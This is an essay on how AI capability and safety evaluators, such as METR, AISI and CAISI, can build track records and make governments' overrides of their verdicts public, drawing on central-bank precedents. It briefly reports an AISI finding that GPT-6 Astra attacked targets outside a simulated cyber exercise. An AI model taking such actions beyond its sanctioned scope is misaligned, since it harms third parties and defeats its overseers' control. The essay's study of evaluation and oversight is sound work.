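Small, public sets of tasks are another weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks covered the range of one to four hours that mattered in 2025. Their topics were public, so a developer could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outsiders could find these faults because METR had published enough for them to check.

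Even a correct trend may describe the tests better than it describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Other people made these extrapolations, so the gap counts less against METR than against those who use its chart to make forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) draws the opposite lesson from METR's work at Anthropic and forecasts AI that outperforms the best human researchers during 2027. Readers will be able to judge between the two views by the end of that year.

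### Flaws and second opinions

A developer can check a specific flaw in a model's safeguards within hours by trying the attack. In their system cards, developers have credited AISI with finding several such flaws. Other findings concern the model's behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in simulated cyber exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Another tester with access to the models could repeat the comparison.

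A list of confirmed flaws shows that the testers are skilled, but not how much they missed. Two teams working separately could estimate that. Suppose AISI finds 20 flaws in a model and a second team finds 15, including 10 that AISI also found. The second team found half of AISI's flaws, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, which puts the total near 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. More could remain, because both teams may miss the same difficult flaws.

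The most thorough outside check of a safety claim so far concerned Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates the ability to find software weaknesses from the ability to build attacks that use them, which Anthropic had described together. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of building attacks, and the results supported Anthropic's claim, placing the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

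The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have found more only because they searched harder. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and reported four false positives. Epoch AI also had to take many of its scores from the developers' own documents, so it checked Anthropic's reasoning more thoroughly than Anthropic's measurements.

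Two evaluators can reach conflicting conclusions about the same model without either being wrong. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the commercial tester Irregular, concluded that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI then reported that GPT-6 Astra had broken into its Zero Energy network, which follows many standard defensive practices, in all 11 runs that finished. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security staff were watching AISI's network and that a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Irregular may therefore have set a harder test.

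NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) introduces guidance on evaluation statistics that helps explain such cases. It separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. NIST recommends that evaluators state which one they mean and disclose their assumptions.

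The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, its true success rate on that network is at least 78% at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). But all 12 runs were on one network, so they are a sample of one as evidence about hardened networks in general. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment by Princeton researchers on another NIST draft, adds that benchmark scores can differ from how AI agents perform in real use. That draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledged in early 2026 that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

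### How many years?

How long an evaluator needs to build a track record depends on what it wants to be trusted about. A body that published one dated forecast of AI capabilities each month could have 26 results in a little over two years. Overlapping forecasts would carry less information, so four or five years is a fairer estimate. The Bank of England had published forecasts for about four years when Gordon Brown gave it control of interest rates. AISI and METR could have a similar record by about 2030, if their tests stay hard enough to measure new models.

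Collecting verdicts on whether models are safe will take far longer. NIST lists about seven public assessments of named models since late 2024. Even if outsiders could check every verdict, at that pace the US centre would need more than seven years to collect 26 and about 85 years to collect 300. If a much larger body assessed 30 models a year and outsiders could check half of them, it would still need 20 years to reach 300, and most of those models would be long out of use.

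An AI evaluator could use its record on routine forecasts to win trust in its hardest judgments, as the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) did, but with less justification. The CBO used much the same methods for large and small bills, whereas measuring the length of cyber tasks a model can finish is a different skill from judging whether the model would deceive its operators.

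## Which practices make a safety verdict costly to override?

An evaluator may need decades to prove its safety verdicts right, so it has to protect them by other means until then. Under the inequality set out earlier, it can deter an override by making the verdict more likely to become known, making people believe it more firmly, or increasing the political damage an override would do. Six practices can each do at least one of these, though officials have ways around all of them.

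### Announcing dates and thresholds before testing

People notice a missing report only if they expected one. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a calendar of its releases, so the public could see that the unemployment rate for October 2025 was missing. The Bank of Canada keeps a calendar though no law requires it to. Ambler, Kronick and Koeppl (2025), in *Don't Take It for Granted*, note that it publishes a Monetary Policy Report four times a year and announces interest rates on eight fixed dates. CAISSI has published its assessments at irregular intervals, so readers can't infer anything from three months without one.

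Announcing a threshold before testing makes it harder to soften a report's verdict unnoticed. Suppose an evaluator announces that it will call a model dangerous if the model takes over a simulated company network in at least 3 of 10 attempts, and a model later succeeds in 4. An official who wants a milder verdict has to get the threshold raised to at least 5, and readers will see the change. If the evaluator had chosen its threshold after the test, outsiders couldn't have known whether it chose 5 for sound reasons or to avoid calling the model dangerous.

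The best evidence for registering outcomes in advance comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a benefit, but only 2 of the 25 published later did. Around 2000, researchers began publicly registering their main outcome before a trial started, so they could no longer pick the most flattering result afterwards. Better routine care may explain part of the fall, because it leaves less for a new drug to improve.

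An AI evaluator usually can't name an unreleased model in its calendar without the developer's consent. It could instead promise to publish either a verdict or a statement that it had no access within 60 days of every major release by a listed company. Thresholds go out of date, as AISI found when two OpenAI models beat its hardest simulated network. The evaluator should therefore announce each new threshold before it sees the next model's results.

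Officials could defeat the practice by postponing the tests or keeping the thresholds secret. Executive Order 14409 classifies the American threshold for cyber abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. A private evaluator can publish a calendar without a law, and a government evaluator can do so if its minister allows it. But the minister can later cancel the calendar unless a statute requires it.

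### Sealing each finished report

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns any file into 64 characters, and even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different code. The fingerprint of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop changes the beginning to ef537f25.

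An evaluator could use fingerprints like this:

1. On 3 March its testers finish a report that includes the words "can plan an attack" and publish the file's fingerprint the same day.
2. On 20 April the ministry releases the report, which now reads "may offer limited assistance".
3. A journalist runs the released file through free software and gets a different fingerprint.

The journalist now knows that somebody changed the file after 3 March, but not what they changed or why. Even correcting a spelling mistake would change the fingerprint, so the testers should publish a new one for each version, with a list of the changes.

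If the ministry never releases the report, the fingerprint does not reveal what was in it. The fingerprint is 64 characters long whether the file has one page or a thousand, so it can't contain the text, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from it. Someone could still guess a very short text. If the file held only the word "safe" or "dangerous", anyone could calculate both fingerprints and see which one matched. Testers can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before they calculate its fingerprint.

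A fingerprint shows that a report exists. Readers who count 40 fingerprints and 30 published reports know that ten are missing, whereas Pei's buyers could not tell when a seller had deleted reviews. A fingerprint also makes leaks more believable. If an employee leaks the original report to a newspaper, a ministry can't call the copy a forgery once its fingerprint matches the one from 3 March. The ministry could still say that the testers later changed their minds.

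Public logs of website certificates show how well such records can work. Browsers rely on these certificates, issued by specialised companies, to confirm that a site is genuine. Google developed the logs, which use fingerprints so that nobody can quietly delete an entry. In 2015 its engineers found a logged certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec, the security company that had issued it, admitted to 23 improper test certificates, but outsiders searching the logs soon found more. People caught Symantec by checking the logs, so journalists or researchers would need to check an evaluator's fingerprints too.

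The evaluator also has to publish the fingerprints where its ministry can't erase them. In the 1990s the American company Surety began printing a fingerprint of its customers' records in *The New York Times* every week, so anyone falsifying the record would have had to alter every copy of the newspaper. Testing institutes in different countries could get similar protection by keeping copies of one another's fingerprints.

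Officials could still demand changes before the testers finish, or keep a report in draft indefinitely. Testers can limit this by sealing the raw results on the day of each test, so that officials can influence only the interpretation. Sealing costs almost nothing and needs no law, but a ministry could forbid its own institute to do it, and a developer could forbid it in an access agreement.

### Testing in more than one country

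A government can silence its own testers far more easily than another country's. If three governments each had an even chance of suppressing a finding and decided independently, the chance that all three would suppress it would be one in eight. Argentina's rival price indices had a similar effect, although the government could fine the private firms that published them.

Government evaluators already have a network through which they could run parallel tests. The American centre founded it in November 2024. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists its ten members, which include Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, and reports that they have agreed on practices for automated tests. Shared practices make the members' results easier to compare, but could lead every member to miss the same danger. The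 members are also influenced by their governments' aims. NIST wrote that the American centre takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

Evaluators should publish separate reports on the same model rather than one joint report. A joint report needs the consent of every institute that signs it, so each government involved can block it. When AISI and CAISI each assessed GLM-5.2, neither government could have stopped the other's report.

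GLM-5.2 was an easy case for parallel testing because anyone could download it. Officials can prevent parallel testing of closed models by cutting off access, as the White House reportedly did when it asked American companies to make AISI wait. Private evaluators such as METR offer some protection against a government that wants a finding kept quiet, but developers can refuse them access too. A legal right of access would only partly help, because Britain could not easily force an American company to hand over a model it did not sell there.

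### Publishing scores, errors and dissent

Scoring forecasts gives testers a reason to state what they believe. Weather forecasters have long used the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability they stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a tester who believes there is an 80% chance that outsiders will break a model's safeguards within six months can expect the best score by stating 80%.

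| Probability the tester states | Score if the safeguards break | Score if they hold | Average score the tester should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (softened) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% (honest) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 99% (exaggerated) | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

A tester who believes an event has probability p and states q should expect a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Lower scores are better, so the best choice is always q = p. In Morris's model, an honest adviser plays down a danger to keep a minister's trust. Public scoring would make that adviser's record worse, but only on forecasts that can be checked against what happens. Someone outside the evaluation body should choose the questions, because testers could otherwise fill their record with easy ones.

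Critics will use an evaluation body's published errors against it, as the White House did with the Congressional Budget Office's forecast of insurance sales. A complete list of errors helps readers see each one in proportion, and a body that finds its own mistakes leaves critics fewer to expose.

Recording dissent preserves opinions that a new director or a minister might want forgotten. The Reserve Bank of Australia's board promises, in the *Statement on the Conduct of Monetary Policy* it agreed with the Treasurer (the finance minister), to publish how many members voted each way without naming them, and to release its papers after seven years. In July 2025 the board voted six to three to keep interest rates unchanged, so outsiders could see that a cut was close, and it cut them in August. The Bank of England's published minutes had earlier shown when its Governor disagreed with the Chancellor.

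Anonymous votes would suit AI testers, who may be junior civil servants or may want to work for a developer later. But they could not wait seven years to release the papers, because few models stay in use that long. Officials could defeat the practice by hiring people who never disagree, or by quoting one dissenter as though the whole team were divided. Publishing the vote count guards against such misleading quotation. Australia introduced recorded votes by agreement, so a government evaluator would need the government's tolerance but not a new law. Testers would be safer, though, with legal protection against dismissal for dissent.

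### How Canada made overrides public

In the late 1950s the Bank of Canada's governor, James Coyne, kept credit tight to fight inflation while the economy struggled. The law did not say who should prevail if he and the government disagreed. *Revisiting the Coyne Affair* (Siklos, 2008) recounts that the finance minister, Donald Fleming, had argued in opposition that a government could not shed its responsibility for the bank's actions. In office he declared that the government had "no power over the Bank of Canada". Ministers could therefore blame the bank for the recession without defending a different policy. Coyne, meanwhile, gave 14 speeches in 29 months. According to *The Ebb and Flow of Bank of Canada Independence* (Chant, 2022), they went well beyond monetary policy and strongly criticized the government.

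The government had no formal way to overrule Coyne, so it attacked him personally. Its stated complaint was a pension increase that the bank's directors had approved more than a year earlier. On 23 June 1961 it introduced a one-sentence bill declaring his post vacant, and the House of Commons passed it. The opposition-controlled Senate sent the bill to a committee. In *Statement by J. E. Coyne, Governor of the Bank of Canada* (1961), he told the senators that the bill raised the question of when a governor should resign before his term ends. The Senate sided with him, and he resigned in July with his name cleared.

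His successor, Louis Rasminsky, asked the government to clarify its powers over the bank while it was considering him for the post. He published his terms on 31 July (Rasminsky, 1961). In ordinary times the bank would be responsible for monetary policy. If the government disapproved, it had "the right and the responsibility" to direct the bank, and a governor who could not in good conscience obey should resign. He expected the law to change eventually, but thought the timing mattered little if both sides accepted these principles. They worked under this understanding until Parliament wrote the power to direct the bank into law in 1967.

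The rule is now section 14 of the Government of Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985). After consulting the governor and getting cabinet approval, the finance minister can issue a written directive in specific terms for a fixed period. The government must publish it at once in the *Canada Gazette*, the official journal, and put it before Parliament within 15 days. Siklos notes that the law left out the governor's duty to resign. But according to MNI's *BOC Needs Better Legal Protection Of Its Autonomy*, past governors have signalled that they would resign if they received a directive.

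Australia had already passed a similar law in 1959. A witness quoted in the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Views on the bill* traced the law to a 1930s clash between the Treasurer, Ted Theodore, and the chair of the Commonwealth Bank, then the country's central bank. The current text, in the Federal Register of Legislation (2025), requires the government to tell the board that it accepts responsibility for the policy it imposes.

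| | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| In law since | 1967 | 1959 |
| What the government issues | A written directive for a fixed period | A formal order that sets the policy |
| When the public learns of it | At once in the *Gazette*, and in Parliament within 15 days | In Parliament within 15 sitting days |
| The central bank's side | No duty to publish it | The board's statement goes to Parliament with the government's |
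| Times used | Never | Never |

Australia's rule is better for the public, because readers get both sides' reasons together. Canada's gives faster notice and makes the directive expire.

Governments may have left these powers alone because using them is politically damaging. But serious disagreements may also have been rare, or the banks may have given way before anyone needed an order, as Lohmann's model predicts. Chant reports a former Canadian governor's suggestion that a government considered a directive at least once. The best sign of deterrence comes from Australia in 2024. Ministers had planned to abolish the power, as a review had recommended, but AAP's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* reports that they kept it in a deal with the Greens, who had wanted the government to use it to force a cut in interest rates. Ministers refused to use it, perhaps because they didn't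 want to answer for the result, or perhaps because they thought a cut was wrong.

Even a public directive takes effect before Parliament can discuss it. Ambler and colleagues propose requiring the finance minister to bring the directive to Parliament as a motion first, so that the opposition could question it and financial markets could react. An AI decision might be too urgent to wait for a debate, but a minister could act at once and face the debate within days.

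An AI version would require a minister who overrides a verdict to publish the verdict, the decision, the reasons for it and its end date together. The minister could direct what happens to the model but could not change the finding. No evaluator can impose this rule, but a sought-after candidate for director could ask for it before accepting the job, as Rasminsky did. A government could also begin with a signed statement. Australia first formalised its central bank's independence that way in 1996, according to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*.

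Officials can evade the rule by putting nothing in writing. Ambler and colleagues point out that in 2023 Canada's finance minister and three provincial premiers commented publicly on the bank's interest rate decision, and none of them needed a directive to do so. ABC News described the White House's request for reports from CAISSI as informal. The June 2026 order to stop publishing became known because people familiar with it talked to reporters, according to Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents on the government's testing framework and reached an agreement in September. Officials then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

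### Giving other people a reason to need the verdict

A minister who suppresses a safety report has to answer to more people if insurers use it to set prices and hospitals use it to choose software than if only researchers read it. American insurers paid for the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical goods for fire risk since 1894. Insurers lose money when a product they thought safe burns down a building, so they want accurate tests, and they have the money and contacts to complain if someone interferes.

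An AI evaluator could attract such users by writing verdicts that answer their questions. An overall danger rating would help a bank less than a finding on whether an outsider can trick a model into revealing customers' records. Courts could also become users, since a person harmed by a model might cite a published warning as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Even if a minister has withheld the report, the developer may have a copy that a judge can order it to hand over. Foreign regulators would be especially valuable users, because the minister at home can't tell them to stop asking for verdicts.

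Cole and Cooley argue that credit ratings went wrong because banks needed the label more than the information. An evaluator should therefore favor users who lose money when a verdict is wrong over users who only need a certificate. Heavier reliance on verdicts protects testers, but it also gives developers more to gain from a lenient verdict, and so more reason to press testers for one.

Officials could weaken the users of safety verdicts by shielding developers from lawsuits or by limiting who sees the results. Executive Order 14409 gives "trusted partners" early use of frontier models, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that it sets no public criteria for choosing them. A company that depends on an official's favour for early access is less likely to criticise that official. Insurers and buyers can use a published verdict without a new law, but only a law could require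 a regulator or a public hospital to consider it.

### When publication would help attackers

When a full report would help attackers, an evaluator can usually still publish its conclusion. It could name the model version, the type of danger and the date of the test, and say whether the model passed the announced threshold. It should also say how much it left out, who decided to omit it and when it will review that decision. If the testers seal each paragraph separately, readers can check that nobody rewrote the published ones.

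Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers, reads secret material and sends its reports to the Prime Minister. The Prime Minister can have damaging passages removed, and the committee marks the cuts with asterisks. In October 2019 it sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference. His government did not clear the report before the December election, and the committee could not publish it until July 2020. The chair had told the public that the report was ready, so the delay became a campaign issue, but voters went to the polls without reading it. If an AI evaluation body publishes redacted verdicts in a similar way, it therefore needs a deadline for releasing them.

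Outsiders with security clearance can check the classified standards. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint existing research centres that work for the government, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to do this. These centres have secure buildings and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal deals well with commercial pressure but less well with political pressure. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the reviewers would be checking an agency of the department they depend on for contracts. A stronger panel would include some reviewers chosen by the opposition in the legislature or by an allied government, and would publish its conclusion.

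### The right to decide against advice

If overriding AI testers became too politically damaging, ministers might defer to them even on how much risk to accept, which elected officials should decide. Ministers may also be right when experts are wrong, as Kenneth Clarke was about interest rates in 1995.

Canada's rule answers much of this objection, because it confirms the government's authority to decide. Even Coyne, who fought the government, held that it must be supreme in economic policy. But the rule stops the government from denying responsibility. Chant calls the directive a "safety valve" and thinks it should be hard to use but always available. Some witnesses defended Australia's power in the same way, and one told senators that it could matter in a national crisis. The review that recommended abolishing the power took the opposing view that countries whose governments intervened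 in monetary policy had suffered higher inflation (Senate Economics Legislation Committee, 2024). That argument is weaker for AI releases, because the testers make no decision that ministers could intervene in.

An open override can still hurt a minister who turns out to be right, because the headlines come long before the evidence. Giving the override an end date helps, because both sides then have to compare the verdict and the minister's reasons with what has happened since. Testers should also avoid using their findings to campaign for a policy. Coyne's speeches gave the government its strongest complaint against him, and an evaluator that campaigned would give a minister a similar excuse. Fixed publication dates would also stop testers from timing a report to do a minister the most harm.

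The table shows how far each practice can go without a law. A private evaluator can take the steps in the second column unless its agreement with a developer forbids them, while a government institute may need its minister to tolerate even these.

| Practice | What an evaluator can do alone | What needs the government's tolerance | What needs a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and thresholds | Publish its own calendar and thresholds | Let a government institute keep to its calendar | A duty to publish that a minister can't cancel |
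| Sealed record | Publish a fingerprint of each report and test result | Let an institute seal reports that ministers may withhold | A ban on altering sealed reports |
| Parallel testing | Test open-weight models and publish separately | Share confidential results with institutes abroad | A right to test closed models |
| Scores, errors and dissent | Score its forecasts and list its mistakes | Publish disagreements among officials | Protection from dismissal for dissent |
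| Open overrides | Ask for written overrides before a director accepts the post | A signed promise by ministers | A duty to publish that binds later governments |
| Outside users | Write verdicts that insurers and buyers can use | Give foreign regulators and cleared reviewers the full results | A duty on regulators to consider each verdict |
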